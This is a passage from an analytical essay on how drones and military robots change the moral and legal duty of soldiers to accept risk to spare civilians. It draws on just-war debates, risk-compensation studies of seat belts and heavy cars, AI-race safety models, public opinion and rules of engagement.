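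Margalit and Walzer replied to the ranking with four versions of one story, recounted in Sloane's *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*. Hezbollah captures Manara, an Israeli kibbutz near the Lebanese border, and uses civilians as shields. The civilians are Israeli residents in the first version, friendly volunteers from abroad in the second, and foreigners who came to protest against Israeli policy in the third. In the fourth, the kibbutz is empty when Hezbollah arrives, and Hezbollah brings in villagers from southern Lebanon. The army has to retake the kibbutz in every version, and Margalit and Walzer think it must take the same care each time, whatever the civilians' nationality or opinions. Their rule is to fight among foreign civilians as carefully as if they were one's own.

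Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books in June 2009 that Manara is under effective Israeli control, so their doctrine would already protect everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer pointed out that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer had the better argument here, and it is difficult to see what "effective control" could mean if Israel would still have it after Hezbollah captured the kibbutz.

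The other part of the exchange matters more for drones. Kasher and Yadlin accepted Walzer's view that soldiers must bear "costs" to spare civilians, but denied that these had to include danger. They wrote that in Gaza in 2008–09 Israel had distributed leaflets, fired non-lethal warning shots and made more than 150,000 warning calls. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people never leave, because they are old or ill, are looking after someone who is, or have nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare them has to find out whether they are still there, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

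A letter from the historian Zeev Sternhell, published that August alongside one from Avineri, gave an example of what can happen when an army relies on warnings. On 16 January 2009, two Israeli tank shells hit the home of a Gaza doctor, Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, and killed three of his daughters and a niece. The defence ministry said troops had seen figures on the third floor who seemed to be directing sniper fire, and it blamed the doctor for ignoring warnings to leave. Sternhell blamed a "zero-risk principle" that he traced to Kasher and Yadlin. They deny holding any such principle, and Margalit and Walzer believed the army's official position was closer to their own. It is therefore uncertain whether the doctrine influenced the tank crew, but the case still supports the point about people who stay after a warning.

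Avineri, an Israeli political scientist, objected that no democratic leader would risk soldiers for enemy civilians as readily as for the country's own. Margalit and Walzer answered that a state must protect its own civilians from every attack, but foreign civilians only from attacks it carries out. Luban adds that soldiers are free to take heroic risks for their own people, as long as the minimum risk they must accept is the same for all civilians. He compares a lower minimum for foreigners to driving less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are not fellow citizens.

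Sloane found a more serious weakness, which is that the rule sets no level of care. A government that readily sacrifices its own civilians, as he expects North Korea's would, could follow the rule and sacrifice the enemy's just as readily. The rule therefore needs a minimum level of care that does not depend on how a state treats its own people. Sloane also argues that no army has ever followed the rule. NATO would hardly have bombed Kosovo as it did if its own citizens had lived there, yet a committee reporting to the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found no clear violation of proportionality. This counts against the rule as a statement of the law, though not as a moral principle.

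Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, similarly criticized Walzer's later formula, that soldiers should accept "some risk". They argue that a soldier can always ask why the state is exposing him to more danger than the mission requires, and that "some risk" is too vague an answer because each commander would define it differently. They are right that soldiers need a more definite answer, and this is a reason for an army to set the level of risk in its orders. It does not show that the level should be zero.

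### Where Luban and McMahan set the level

Luban argues that because a soldier's life is worth no more than a civilian's, soldiers must at a minimum not impose a larger risk on civilians to spare themselves a smaller one. The risk transfer ratio must therefore not exceed one. He calls this the simplest form of the idea, and thinks soldiers must sometimes accept more danger than they spare civilians, although he does not say how much more. One reason is that soldiers, like firefighters, belong to a profession with risk at its core. Another is that they create the danger in question. He compares them to someone whose blasting work goes wrong and who should not run away and leave bystanders to face the consequences.

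In the example of the family's house, the immediate drone strike has a ratio of 14, and the strike after hours of watching has a ratio of 1.5. Both exceed the one-to-one limit, so the commander should send the soldiers. If watching even longer reduced each family member's risk from 10% to 8%, the ratio would be exactly one and the strike would be within the limit. The standard is demanding, and here the answer depends on a difference of two percentage points, which no real commander could estimate.

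Luban rejects the objection that soldiers matter more than civilians because the army needs them to win. He calls this double counting. A soldier counts the same as anyone else as a person, and the army can order him into danger precisely because he is also a military asset that it may use up. Luban also denies that a soldier's life is worth more because he may save others later, since the civilian who dies might have saved lives too, for example as a surgeon. McMahan is more accommodating, and allows an army to protect its soldiers in ways that endanger civilians if it needs those soldiers to achieve a just aim and fewer innocent people will die wrongfully as a result.

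McMahan argues for a similar duty on different grounds. He considers only soldiers fighting for a just cause, because he thinks an unjust aim cannot justify any civilian deaths. These soldiers must accept risk partly because it is their job, and partly because killing an innocent person is generally worse than letting someone die, even when the soldier would be letting himself die. The first reason is weaker for conscripts, and Galai, Margalit and Walzer discussed whether an army of conscripts and reservists consists of combatants or of civilians bearing arms. McMahan answers that people often have a duty to serve when a just war needs them, so only those whom the state conscripts unjustly escape the professional duty.

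He also thinks that soldiers owe less to civilians whom the fighting is meant to save. Suppose a government is about to kill 50 of its 100 prisoners, chosen at random, and a rescue would prevent this but accidentally kill five prisoners. The rescue raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so it is fair for the prisoners, but not for neutral bystanders, to bear some of its risk. On this view, NATO could shift some, but not all, of its pilots' risk onto the Kosovo Albanians it was protecting. A family that happens to live below a wanted man would usually be bystanders, to whom soldiers owe the most.

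Walzer, Luban and McMahan thus agree that the duty is real but limited, and some soldiers think so too. Luban put the question to officers who taught ethics at West Point, the American military academy. Three majors who had fought in Iraq replied, and all thought soldiers should accept some extra risk or give their own lives no extra weight. One said that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. Luban notes that the group is small and unrepresentative.

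### "Feasible" precautions and military advantage

Additional Protocol I does not specify how much danger to soldiers makes a precaution infeasible. Luban argues that "feasible" cannot mean everything technically possible, however much it endangers soldiers, or only what adds no risk to them, because the duty would then be nearly empty. When states negotiated the treaty, some delegations wanted the word to allow for whatever was relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC's commentary rejects this as too broad, and Luban presumes that the drafters left the word vague because they never agreed.

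Soldiers' safety can also affect the proportionality test, if protecting one's own force counts as a military advantage. Luban, Kasher and Yadlin all accept that it does. The more weight it is given, the more civilian deaths the law will permit. Luban argues that the treaty implies his one-to-one limit here, so bombing a house instead of raiding it may not kill more additional civilians than the number of soldiers it saves. But he concedes that the treaty gives no such figure, and the comparison is simple only if both methods are equally likely to succeed. If the target might escape a raid, bombing has a further advantage. A commander might also count the same soldiers' safety twice, first to call the raid infeasible and then to call the bombing proportionate.

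The statute of the International Criminal Court is more permissive, because it punishes only civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. Luban regards this as a threshold for criminal conviction, not a guide to how soldiers should behave. McMahan doubts that proportionality can settle how much danger soldiers must accept. An attack might be proportionate, and necessary to achieve its aim with the fewest innocent deaths overall, yet leave open whether the soldiers should have chosen a method that killed fewer civilians but more soldiers.

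Luban denies that a government's fear of losing voters' support can justify more civilian deaths, because the treaty refers to military advantage, not political advantage. He adds that if a public's fear of casualties counted, the most fearful countries would be entitled to kill the most foreign civilians. This would create a moral hazard, since voters could more easily support a war if people abroad bore its risks.

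Experts disagree about how many civilian deaths a military target justifies, which is the judgment that proportionality requires. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes an experiment by Daniel Statman, a philosopher who helped draft the Israeli army's ethical code, and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a public policy specialist. They asked 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The experts did not agree on a number, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Questionnaire answers may not predict what either group of officers does in war. If experts cannot agree on how many civilian deaths are justified, they are unlikely to agree on how many soldiers' lives an army should risk to prevent those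 deaths.

Extreme cases may be easier to judge. In an interview with Haaretz (2026), Walzer described television footage of a six- or seven-storey building collapsing in Gaza, after which an army spokesman said that a Hamas observation unit had been on the roof. Walzer stressed that he was judging from New York, but said that a unit on the roof did not justify destroying 40 apartments.

### Removing the soldier

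Luban's argument assumes that attacking from a distance is less discriminating than sending soldiers in. In a footnote, he admits this might not hold if soldiers had "drones with science-fiction capabilities", but sets that possibility aside. The assumption can fail in two ways.

A distant weapon might become better than a raid at sparing civilians. In the invented figures, a raid on the house gives each family member a 4% risk of death. If a drone strike would lower that risk to 3%, it would be safer for both the family and the soldiers, and nobody would have to decide how to trade one group's safety against the other's.

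Alternatively, a robot might do the dangerous work up close. If it went to the door, called the residents out and waited, the family would face the same 4% risk as in a raid, but no soldier would be in danger. The expected number of deaths in the family is 0.2 with the robot and 3 with an immediate drone strike. The strike therefore adds 2.8 expected deaths without making any soldier safer. Luban's ratio would require dividing by zero, because there is no longer a trade-off between the safety of soldiers and civilians.

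In this situation Kasher and Yadlin agree with their critics. In their example, a terrorist hides in a building with civilians inside. The army could bomb it, send in infantry, or use an armoured tractor to start knocking down the walls until everyone comes out. They reject sending infantry because it would put soldiers in danger only to spare civilians. But they hold that the army should choose the tractor over the bomb, because the tractor spares the civilians without adding to the soldiers' risk. They say that the tractor avoids collateral damage, which overlooks the residents' homes. The robot at the door also spares civilians without adding to the soldiers' risk, so even the doctrine that requires soldiers to accept the least risk would require the army to use the robot if it could. A robot also makes it easier to act on Margalit and Walzer's point about warnings, because it can check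 whether anyone has stayed behind.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar argument for autonomous weapons. A soldier who cannot tell whether a person in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A machine has no life to lose, so its designers can make it hold fire until the evidence is clear, even if the other person shoots first. An army could send a machine in Richards's place to shout into every cellar and wait for an answer.

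This would prevent only the mistakes that soldiers make because they are afraid for themselves. The drone operators in Kabul were in no danger from the people in the courtyard and still misread what they saw. Gunfire from a house shows that someone inside is hostile, but not who else is there. The benefit also depends on the army's orders, which may allow the machine to use force to protect itself.

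The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a commander must not expose soldiers to a lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve a good end that safer means could not achieve. If a drone can do a justified job as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander has a duty to use the drone. This is close to Kasher and Yadlin's demand that the state justify each danger to the soldier. But the duty applies only if the safer method works as well and respects the same moral limits. If sparing the family is part of the job, Strawser's principle favours the robot over the raid, but it does not favour the immediate drone strike over the raid, because the risk soldiers take in the raid saves 2.8 expected lives compared with the strike.

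An army could still give three reasons for not sending a machine to the door, the first of which is cost. Under Luban's distinction between persons and assets, a robot is only an asset. Suppose it costs $100,000 and has a one in five chance of being destroyed at the house. The expected loss is $20,000, or about $7,000 for each of the 2.8 lives it would save compared with an immediate strike. An army that refused to pay this could hardly claim to value those lives as highly as its soldiers'. The army has a better reason if it has only one robot and will need it to save people the next day. McMahan's exception for soldiers needed to win a just war could then cover the machine too, but the army would have to show that losing it was likely to lead to deaths.

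Another reason is that the mission might fail, because a robot that calls the family out also warns the target, who may escape or set off explosives. Walzer accepts that precautions must not endanger the mission. Kasher and Yadlin reply that this exception cancels the duty altogether, because any attempt to separate terrorists from their neighbours gives up surprise. They overstate the point, since losing some surprise may barely change the odds of success. But replacing soldiers with machines does not remove the risk of failure. If a warning lowered the chance of catching the target from 90% to 60%, the commander would have to weigh that loss against the danger to the family, just as he would with soldiers, but he could no longer cite his soldiers' safety as a further reason to strike at once.

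Delay can also endanger people elsewhere, which is often the best reason for striking early. Kasher and Yadlin describe terrorists in a Gaza building who are about to fire a missile at the Israeli town of Sderot, where it could kill 20 people. Soldiers would arrive too late, and a ground robot probably would too. The Iraqi soldiers under sniper fire in Mosul would have been in the same danger whether or not the coalition's aircraft had a crew. Luban's ratio still applies in such cases, but the relevant soldiers are the ones on the ground.

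Commanders can misjudge whether waiting would endanger anyone, as the one responsible for the Kabul strike did. Kasher and Yadlin report that Israel once postponed an attempt to kill a wanted man, Salah Shehadeh, to avoid harming civilians. They argue that waiting is reasonable when intelligence suggests that another opportunity will come, but that an army should not assume one will. By the same standard, a commander who strikes early to protect others should have evidence that they are in danger.

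## What a deployer can do with a safety gain

When a weapon takes soldiers out of danger, its *deployer*, the army or government that uses it, can carry on as before, attack more carefully, attack more often, or switch to methods that are more dangerous for civilians. Depending on which it does, the same weapon could halve civilian deaths or more than double them.

### Four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 100 operations a year, which kill 5 of its soldiers and 20 civilians. It then adopts a system that keeps all its soldiers alive.

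| Outcome | Operations | Civilian deaths per operation | Civilian deaths | Soldiers' deaths | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the system | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Kept | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Shared | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Expanded | 300 | 0.15 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Transferred | 100 | 0.23 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The army *keeps* the gain if nothing changes except that five more soldiers survive. It *shares* the gain if it attacks more slowly and carefully now that waiting no longer endangers anyone on its side. It *expands* if it launches more operations because they have become less dangerous for its soldiers. It *transfers* risk if it protects its soldiers by a method that is deadlier for civilians, such as bombing houses it used to raid.

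In the expanded case, each operation kills a quarter fewer civilians on average, but the yearly total rises from 20 to 45. An army that published only its civilian deaths per strike could report an improvement while the total more than doubled. At an average of 0.15 deaths per operation, 133 operations a year would keep the total at about 20. To carry out 300 without raising the total, the army would have to cut deaths per operation by two thirds, from 0.2 to about 0.07.

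In the transferred case, five fewer soldiers and three more civilians die, so total deaths fall from 25 to 23. Anyone who counts only the total will record an improvement. Luban's risk transfer ratio is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, which is within his one-to-one limit. The trade might therefore be permissible by his minimum standard, but the people living in the area would have been safer if the army had not bought the system.

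Armies can also combine these outcomes. An army that tripled its operations while being as careful as in the shared case would kill 30 civilians a year, more than before. An army that keeps a safety gain it could have shared with civilians is still neglecting a precaution.

### Externality, risk compensation and moral hazard

People often use these three terms interchangeably, but they explain different outcomes.

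An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who makes it. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) studies heavy cars, which protect the people inside them and endanger the people they hit. Externalities help explain why an army might keep a safety gain for itself instead of sharing it with civilians. More careful attacks take longer and lead to more missed targets, while most of the benefit goes to people in another country. The idea does not by itself predict that a new weapon will cause more civilian deaths, since these were an externality long before drones.

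*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. This can happen without involving anyone else. Risk compensation explains why an army might take on missions that were once too dangerous for its soldiers.

*Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else bears the loss, as when a cyclist with good insurance stops locking their bicycle. It explains the transferred outcome, in which the army picks the deadlier method because its own people won't be the ones who die. It can also explain why an army expands too far.

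Some expansion is reasonable, as a simple model shows. Suppose a government attacks a target whenever it expects the attack to save more lives than it takes. Before the system, each attack kills an average of 0.05 of its soldiers and 0.20 civilians. A government that counted everyone equally would attack only if it expected to save more than 0.25 lives. If the new system reduces the average deaths to 0.15 civilians and no soldiers, the same government would reasonably attack more often, because each attack kills fewer people. A government that counted only its own soldiers would previously have attacked only if it expected to save more than 0.05 lives, and would now attack a target of any value.

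Real governments fall somewhere in between, because they must give foreign civilians some weight under the rule of proportionality. But in the model, danger to soldiers can also protect civilians by accident. If a target is not worth a soldier's life, the army leaves it alone, which keeps the neighbours safe too. A rise in the number of attacks therefore cannot prove moral hazard without evidence of how much the extra targets were worth.

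### Seat belts and heavy cars

Economists have tested these ideas using road deaths, which can be counted both inside and outside the car. In 1975 Sam Peltzman studied the first American car-safety rules, which dated from 1966 and required seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about a fifth higher without such devices. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of the rate without the rules and found no overall reduction. Drivers seemed to have become less careful, and additional pedestrian deaths offset some of the lives saved inside cars.

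Peltzman no longer defends the statistics. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he called the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still believes that safety rules provoke some offsetting behaviour, and says the dispute is about how much. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) also found some, but its effect was much smaller than the protection the devices gave.

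Studies like these follow one country over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a law from everything else that changed. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) had a better source of comparison, because every American state except New Hampshire introduced a seat-belt law between 1984 and 1997, at different times. The paper also had figures for how many people wore belts in each state.

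Cohen and Einav looked only at the increase in belt use that seat belt laws produced. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths made belts look deadly even for the people wearing them. The laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver for not wearing a belt, and by 11 where they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else. Measured this way, belts saved lives inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

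That result rules out Peltzman's complete offset more firmly than it rules out a small one. In the simpler of their two main calculations, the extra deaths outside cars equaled about an eighth of the lives saved inside. The margin of error ran from slightly fewer deaths outside to extra deaths equal to about two fifths of the lives saved. The other calculation, which used logarithms, pointed to slightly fewer deaths outside. They also found a rise of 8 or 9% in deaths outside cars under the stricter laws, which they couldn't explain and which appeared in one type of calculation but not in another.

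*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the work with data up to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, and the main calculations again showed no effect on people outside. But with more weight given to populous states, three of four calculations showed significantly more deaths outside cars after a state moved from the weaker type of law to the stricter one. Belts clearly save more lives than are lost to any careless driving they encourage, but it is less certain whether they harm people outside the car.

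This is not very reassuring about drones, for two reasons. First, a driver who speeds because he is wearing a seat belt can still die in a crash, so fear still limits how fast he goes, whereas a remote pilot who flies three missions instead of one is in no more danger than before. Second, both studies measured deaths per mile driven, the equivalent of deaths per operation, so they would have missed any extra deaths that came from people driving further. That hardly matters for seat belts, since few people take a longer trip because they are wearing one. But an army may well attack three times as often because it has drones, and deaths per operation would not capture that increase.

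Heavy cars are closer to the transferred outcome, because they can endanger other people even if nobody drives differently. Anderson and Auffhammer used police reports of crashes in eight states and worked out each vehicle's weight from its identification number. In a 2011 version of the study, they found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%. The published version gives a range of 40 to 50%. *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (Link, 2024) reports a more recent estimate of 66% by The Economist.

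To check whether reckless people might simply prefer heavy cars, the economists looked at crashes between two vehicles of equal weight. If heavy cars attracted drivers prone to severe accidents, crashes between two heavy cars should have been deadlier than crashes between two light ones, but they weren't. The result also held when they compared vehicles of the same make and model. They looked only at crashes that had already happened, so if heavy vehicles also crash more often, the full danger to others is greater than their estimate.

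In her working paper *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, White compared the danger to others with the benefit to the driver. She estimated that drivers who replaced cars with pickups and sport utility vehicles prevented 1,400 crashes a year that would have killed people in their own vehicles. They caused another 3,700 that killed people in smaller vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. The ratio is about 2.6, which is roughly Luban's, although it counts fatal crashes instead of lives. The trade becomes worse in heavier vehicles, because weight beyond about 4,000 pounds does little more to protect the people inside, according to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis reported in Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2025).

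In principle, drivers could be made to pay for the danger they impose on others. But Anderson and Auffhammer noted in 2011 that 44 states required $25,000 or less of insurance for each person injured, while the Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million in assessing safety measures. The required insurance therefore covered less than half a percent of the cost of a death. They recommended a fuel tax, or a mileage tax that rises with vehicle weight, so that buyers would take other people's safety into account. People near a drone strike abroad are in a weaker position than American motorists, who can at least vote for such a tax or buy a heavier car.

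### Cheaper safety in a race

Drivers do not usually lose anything by being careful, but armies and companies can lose ground to their rivals. Researchers have modeled how competition between AI developers affects their use of a safety gain. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* starts with a puzzle about a hypothetical breakthrough that makes it cheap to align AI systems, meaning to make them act as people intend. Why might the systems in use be as risky as before several years later, even though every developer has learned how to align them?

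In a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues, each developer chooses how capable to make its system. A more capable system is more likely to beat the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster. After a safety breakthrough, a developer can build the same system at less risk or a more capable system at the old risk. Competition pushes every developer towards greater capability, which can cancel out the whole safety gain.

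Total risk can even end up higher than if nobody had made the breakthrough, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of capability and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice. The more realistic concern is that the safety gain shrinks or disappears.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined a related case, in which computing power becomes cheaper and developers can spend it on either performance or safety. Their model has two equations:

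performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β describe how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. "Safety" is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

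If a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, safety rises by 19%, and a 10% chance of disaster falls to about 8.5%. If θ is 1.5, safety falls by 16%, and the chance of disaster rises to almost 12%, although the developer uses twice as much computing power for safety. Doubling lowers safety if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and raises it if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition determines whether cheaper computing power makes the outcome less safe or safer when identical developers choose their own spending in response to each other.

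Cheap drones could work in a similar way. An army can use the extra flying hours to watch each house for longer or to strike more houses. If it doubles both the watching time and the number of strikes, civilian deaths fall only if the extra watching cuts deaths per strike by more than half.

In these models, a safety gain can also survive under some conditions. In Trager's model, some developers already operate at a "performance boundary", where becoming more capable would be prohibitively expensive. They can't convert extra safety into performance, so the risk falls. Oddly, this implies that safety research helps most when developers care little about safety, because those developers are already pushing performance to its limit. An army would be in a similar position if it were already attacking every target it could find, or had run short of munitions. A system that protected its soldiers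 would not lead to more attacks while those limits held, but AI that finds targets faster would raise the first limit.

Jensen and colleagues found another exception. A developer with a large enough subsidy can get so far ahead of its rivals that it no longer needs to cut corners, although a smaller subsidy can make matters worse.

More recent work supports the link between lower risk and faster racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms facing a low risk of a shared disaster may race forever, while a high risk rules racing out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied how much risk the participants themselves could face. Falling behind drove them to the unsafe option.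 Careful attacks may likewise be the first thing a losing army gives up, whatever its policy was when it bought the system.

In all these models and in the experiment, the people taking the risk can be hurt by it. The developers in Jensen's model are each harmed by a disaster, which gives them some reason to be careful. An army whose strikes kill only foreign civilians has less reason, so the models may underestimate how much of a safety gain such an army would use up. However, the models' results depend on assumed formulas, and nobody has measured θ for a war.

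*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard for the second company alone can reduce safety, while adequate standards for both improve safety and performance. Armies often buy and adapt software similarly, so a rule that binds only the unit using a targeting system could have a similar weakness.

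### Public support when no troops are at risk

Expansion can mean more attacks within a war or more wars. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that people who have to fight and pay for a war themselves will be cautious about starting one. If he was right, weapons that keep a country's own soldiers out of danger remove a reason for caution.

E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* gives an example from Libya in 2011. The War Powers Resolution, an American law of 1973, requires the president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves. The 60 days ran out in May, and in June the White House's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because it involved no American ground troops and no American casualties "or a serious threat thereof". The campaign was by then almost three months old, and it continued without Congress's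 approval, so the argument only helps explain how it lasted. Still, the example shows the soldiers' safety removing a legal obstacle as well as a political one.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, apply the argument to autonomous weapons. They assume that these weapons will kill no more civilians in a given war than human soldiers do, which they consider optimistic. Even then, they argue, a strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home, and rivals of equal strength might start small conflicts that escalate. These risks grow as the technology improves, because the more soldiers machines can replace, the easier it becomes to go to war. They also warn of terrorism by the weaker side, a form of casualty displacement.

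Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose requiring a substantial human presence on the battlefield, which would deliberately keep some soldiers in danger to make governments more reluctant to fight. This conflicts with Strawser's principle against needless risk to soldiers, unless preventing some future war is a good enough reason to endanger a soldier in the present one. Their argument is based on reasoning about incentives rather than data on how often wars occur.

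Survey experiments provide some evidence about voters. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare their answers. They have generally found that people support an attack more readily when no troops are at risk. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, ran a series of these experiments with Americans and concluded that drones have had "important but nuanced" effects on support for force.

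This may exaggerate the weapon's effect. Leaders tend to choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, and people who read about a drone strike may assume that was the case. They may then support the strike because sending troops sounds terrible, rather than because they have become more willing to fight.

In an experiment described by Lawfare, people rated their support for a military operation on a four-point scale. One group read about a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties, another about a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed, and a third about a drone strike that would kill civilians. The prospect of civilian deaths reduced support the most. In a guest post for The American Prospect, the researcher concluded that drones could tempt presidents to use force more often, but that civilian deaths might moderate public support.

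This suggests that American voters care about foreign civilians, and may care more when the weapon is supposed to be accurate. According to a research abstract reposted by beSpacific (2013), precision weapons lead people to expect few civilian deaths and to tolerate them less. If so, a government that buys more accurate weapons comes under some pressure to share the safety gain with foreign civilians.

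The pressure has limits. The strikes in the experiment targeted terrorists, and the researcher warned that people might answer differently about another kind of war. Respondents also knew in advance that civilians would die, which voters usually don't. The American-led coalition acknowledged 23 civilian casualties immediately after the 2017 battle of Raqqa in Syria, while Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars eventually listed more than 1,600 reported deaths. One comparison also can't show how many foreign civilians people would sacrifice to save a soldier. Someone who opposes a strike that kills civilians when the alternative is to do nothing may support it when the alternative is a raid that would kill 25 Americans.

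### More care or more attacks

A deployer can benefit from sharing a safety gain with outsiders. Fewer civilian deaths can help an army keep public support at home and, as American commanders concluded in Iraq, avoid strengthening an insurgency. Remote systems also make it easier to take care, since a pilot who is in no danger can wait before firing. AI could help further if it detected signs of a family that tired analysts had missed.

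More careful attacks let some targets escape, and those targets may go on to kill people. Suppose that in the shared case the army calls off ten of its 100 operations because civilians are nearby. If each of the ten targets later kills one civilian, those deaths cancel out the ten lives the army saved. If only two of them do, the army has still saved eight lives. Whether the added care saves lives overall therefore depends partly on who the targets are, since a man preparing to fire a missile at a town is more likely to kill civilians than a low-ranking fighter asleep at home.

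The same reasoning is the best defence of expansion. A spokesman for the coalition in Syria, quoted by E-International Relations, said the coalition always weighed the risk of a strike against "the cost of not striking", by which he meant leaving ISIS free to hurt more people. An attack that stops a massacre can save more civilians than it kills, so a system that makes such attacks possible may be good for civilians even if more of them die in strikes.

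In the expanded case, the 200 extra operations kill 30 civilians. To reduce civilian deaths overall, they have to prevent more than 30 deaths, or about one for every seven operations. A single operation that saved 20 people, as in Kasher and Yadlin's example of the missile aimed at Sderot, would offset the deaths caused by more than a hundred others. But an army would probably have sent soldiers to stop that missile if they could have arrived in time. The operations it adds once its soldiers are safe will tend to be less urgent, except those against targets that soldiers could never have reached.

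Before the system, the same 200 operations would have killed about 10 soldiers and 40 civilians. If the army believes that the operations prevent between 30 and 50 deaths, it has a consistent reason to carry them out now and not before. If it believes that they prevent more than 50, it should explain why it was unwilling to risk ten soldiers earlier. It may have lacked the troops, or valued their lives above those of the civilians it now says it is protecting. If the operations prevent fewer than 30 deaths, they kill more civilians than they save. The coalition's spokesman did not estimate the harm that not striking would cause.

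## Rules of engagement: the orders that divide the risk

An army's rules of engagement largely determine whether it uses a safety gain to take more care or to attack more often. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that these orders reflect policy as well as law. A government can therefore loosen them without changing any law.

### What each clause costs

Most rules set how certain a commander must be that he has the right target. If his estimates are accurate and he may fire only when he is at least 95% sure, on average no more than one strike in 20 will hit the wrong person. At 80%, up to one in five could. AIN's *ISAF Adopts UK Air Rules* (2009) quotes a senior British air force commander describing a strict standard: "if there is doubt, there is no doubt", and the crew does not release the weapon. Removing doubt usually takes time, and a remote pilot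 can wait more safely than soldiers under fire.

A separate clause sets how certain the commander must be that the strike will not hurt civilians. In Mosul in 2017, the coalition correctly identified the snipers but not the civilians sheltering below them. General David Petraeus, who took command in Afghanistan in 2010, required the officer approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present. An officer who could not tell could approve the strike only under two conditions, which the Department of Defense kept secret but said were related to the risk to coalition and Afghan forces. Such exceptions do not apply when no soldier is in danger, so the officer has to keep looking or call off the strike.

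Rules may also cap the number of civilian deaths expected from a strike. One argument for a cap above zero is that some targets are about to kill the force's own soldiers. That argument no longer applies if the force has no soldiers there, so a safer force can accept a lower cap, except for strikes on targets that endanger other people. But the cap applies to each strike, so total deaths can still rise if there are more strikes.

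Rules of engagement also set the rank of the person who must approve a strike. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) describes an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that came under fire from a compound. One Ranger was badly wounded, and the platoon's grenades and rockets could not get through the walls, so it asked for a missile from a helicopter. Its superiors refused and told it to withdraw. People further from the fight can weigh consequences that the platoon can't see, but the soldiers are in danger while they wait for an answer. If only a drone is on the scene, the force risks at most losing the target while it waits, so it can refer more decisions upwards. But it may instead refer fewer, since a president has less political reason to review an operation in which no American can die.

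The self-defence clause may matter most to civilians. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), from an analysis division of the American Joint Staff, found that troops in Afghanistan harmed civilians mainly by mistaking them for the enemy. The troops were often acting in self-defence against someone who seemed hostile, such as a driver who did not stop at a checkpoint or people digging beside a road. In Iraq, shootings at checkpoints, shootings from convoys and similar incidents caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. Aircrews made the same mistake. On 1 July 2002 an American gunship attacked a wedding party in Deh Rawud, in central Afghanistan, after its crew saw fire from the ground.

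Machines at checkpoints could therefore spare many civilians if they held their fire as Arkin proposes. They could also use the warning lights and non-lethal weapons that JCOA recommends.

### Killing to protect a machine

General Stanley McChrystal, Petraeus's predecessor, issued a directive in 2009 that restricted strikes on homes but made an exception for self-defence. ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reproduces the released text, which still let commanders protect "the lives of their men and women" if no other option would counter the threat. Petraeus kept this wording. Neither general's released text mentions uncrewed machines. Read literally, the exception covers only people's lives, so it would not let a commander bomb a home because someone inside was shooting at an empty vehicle.

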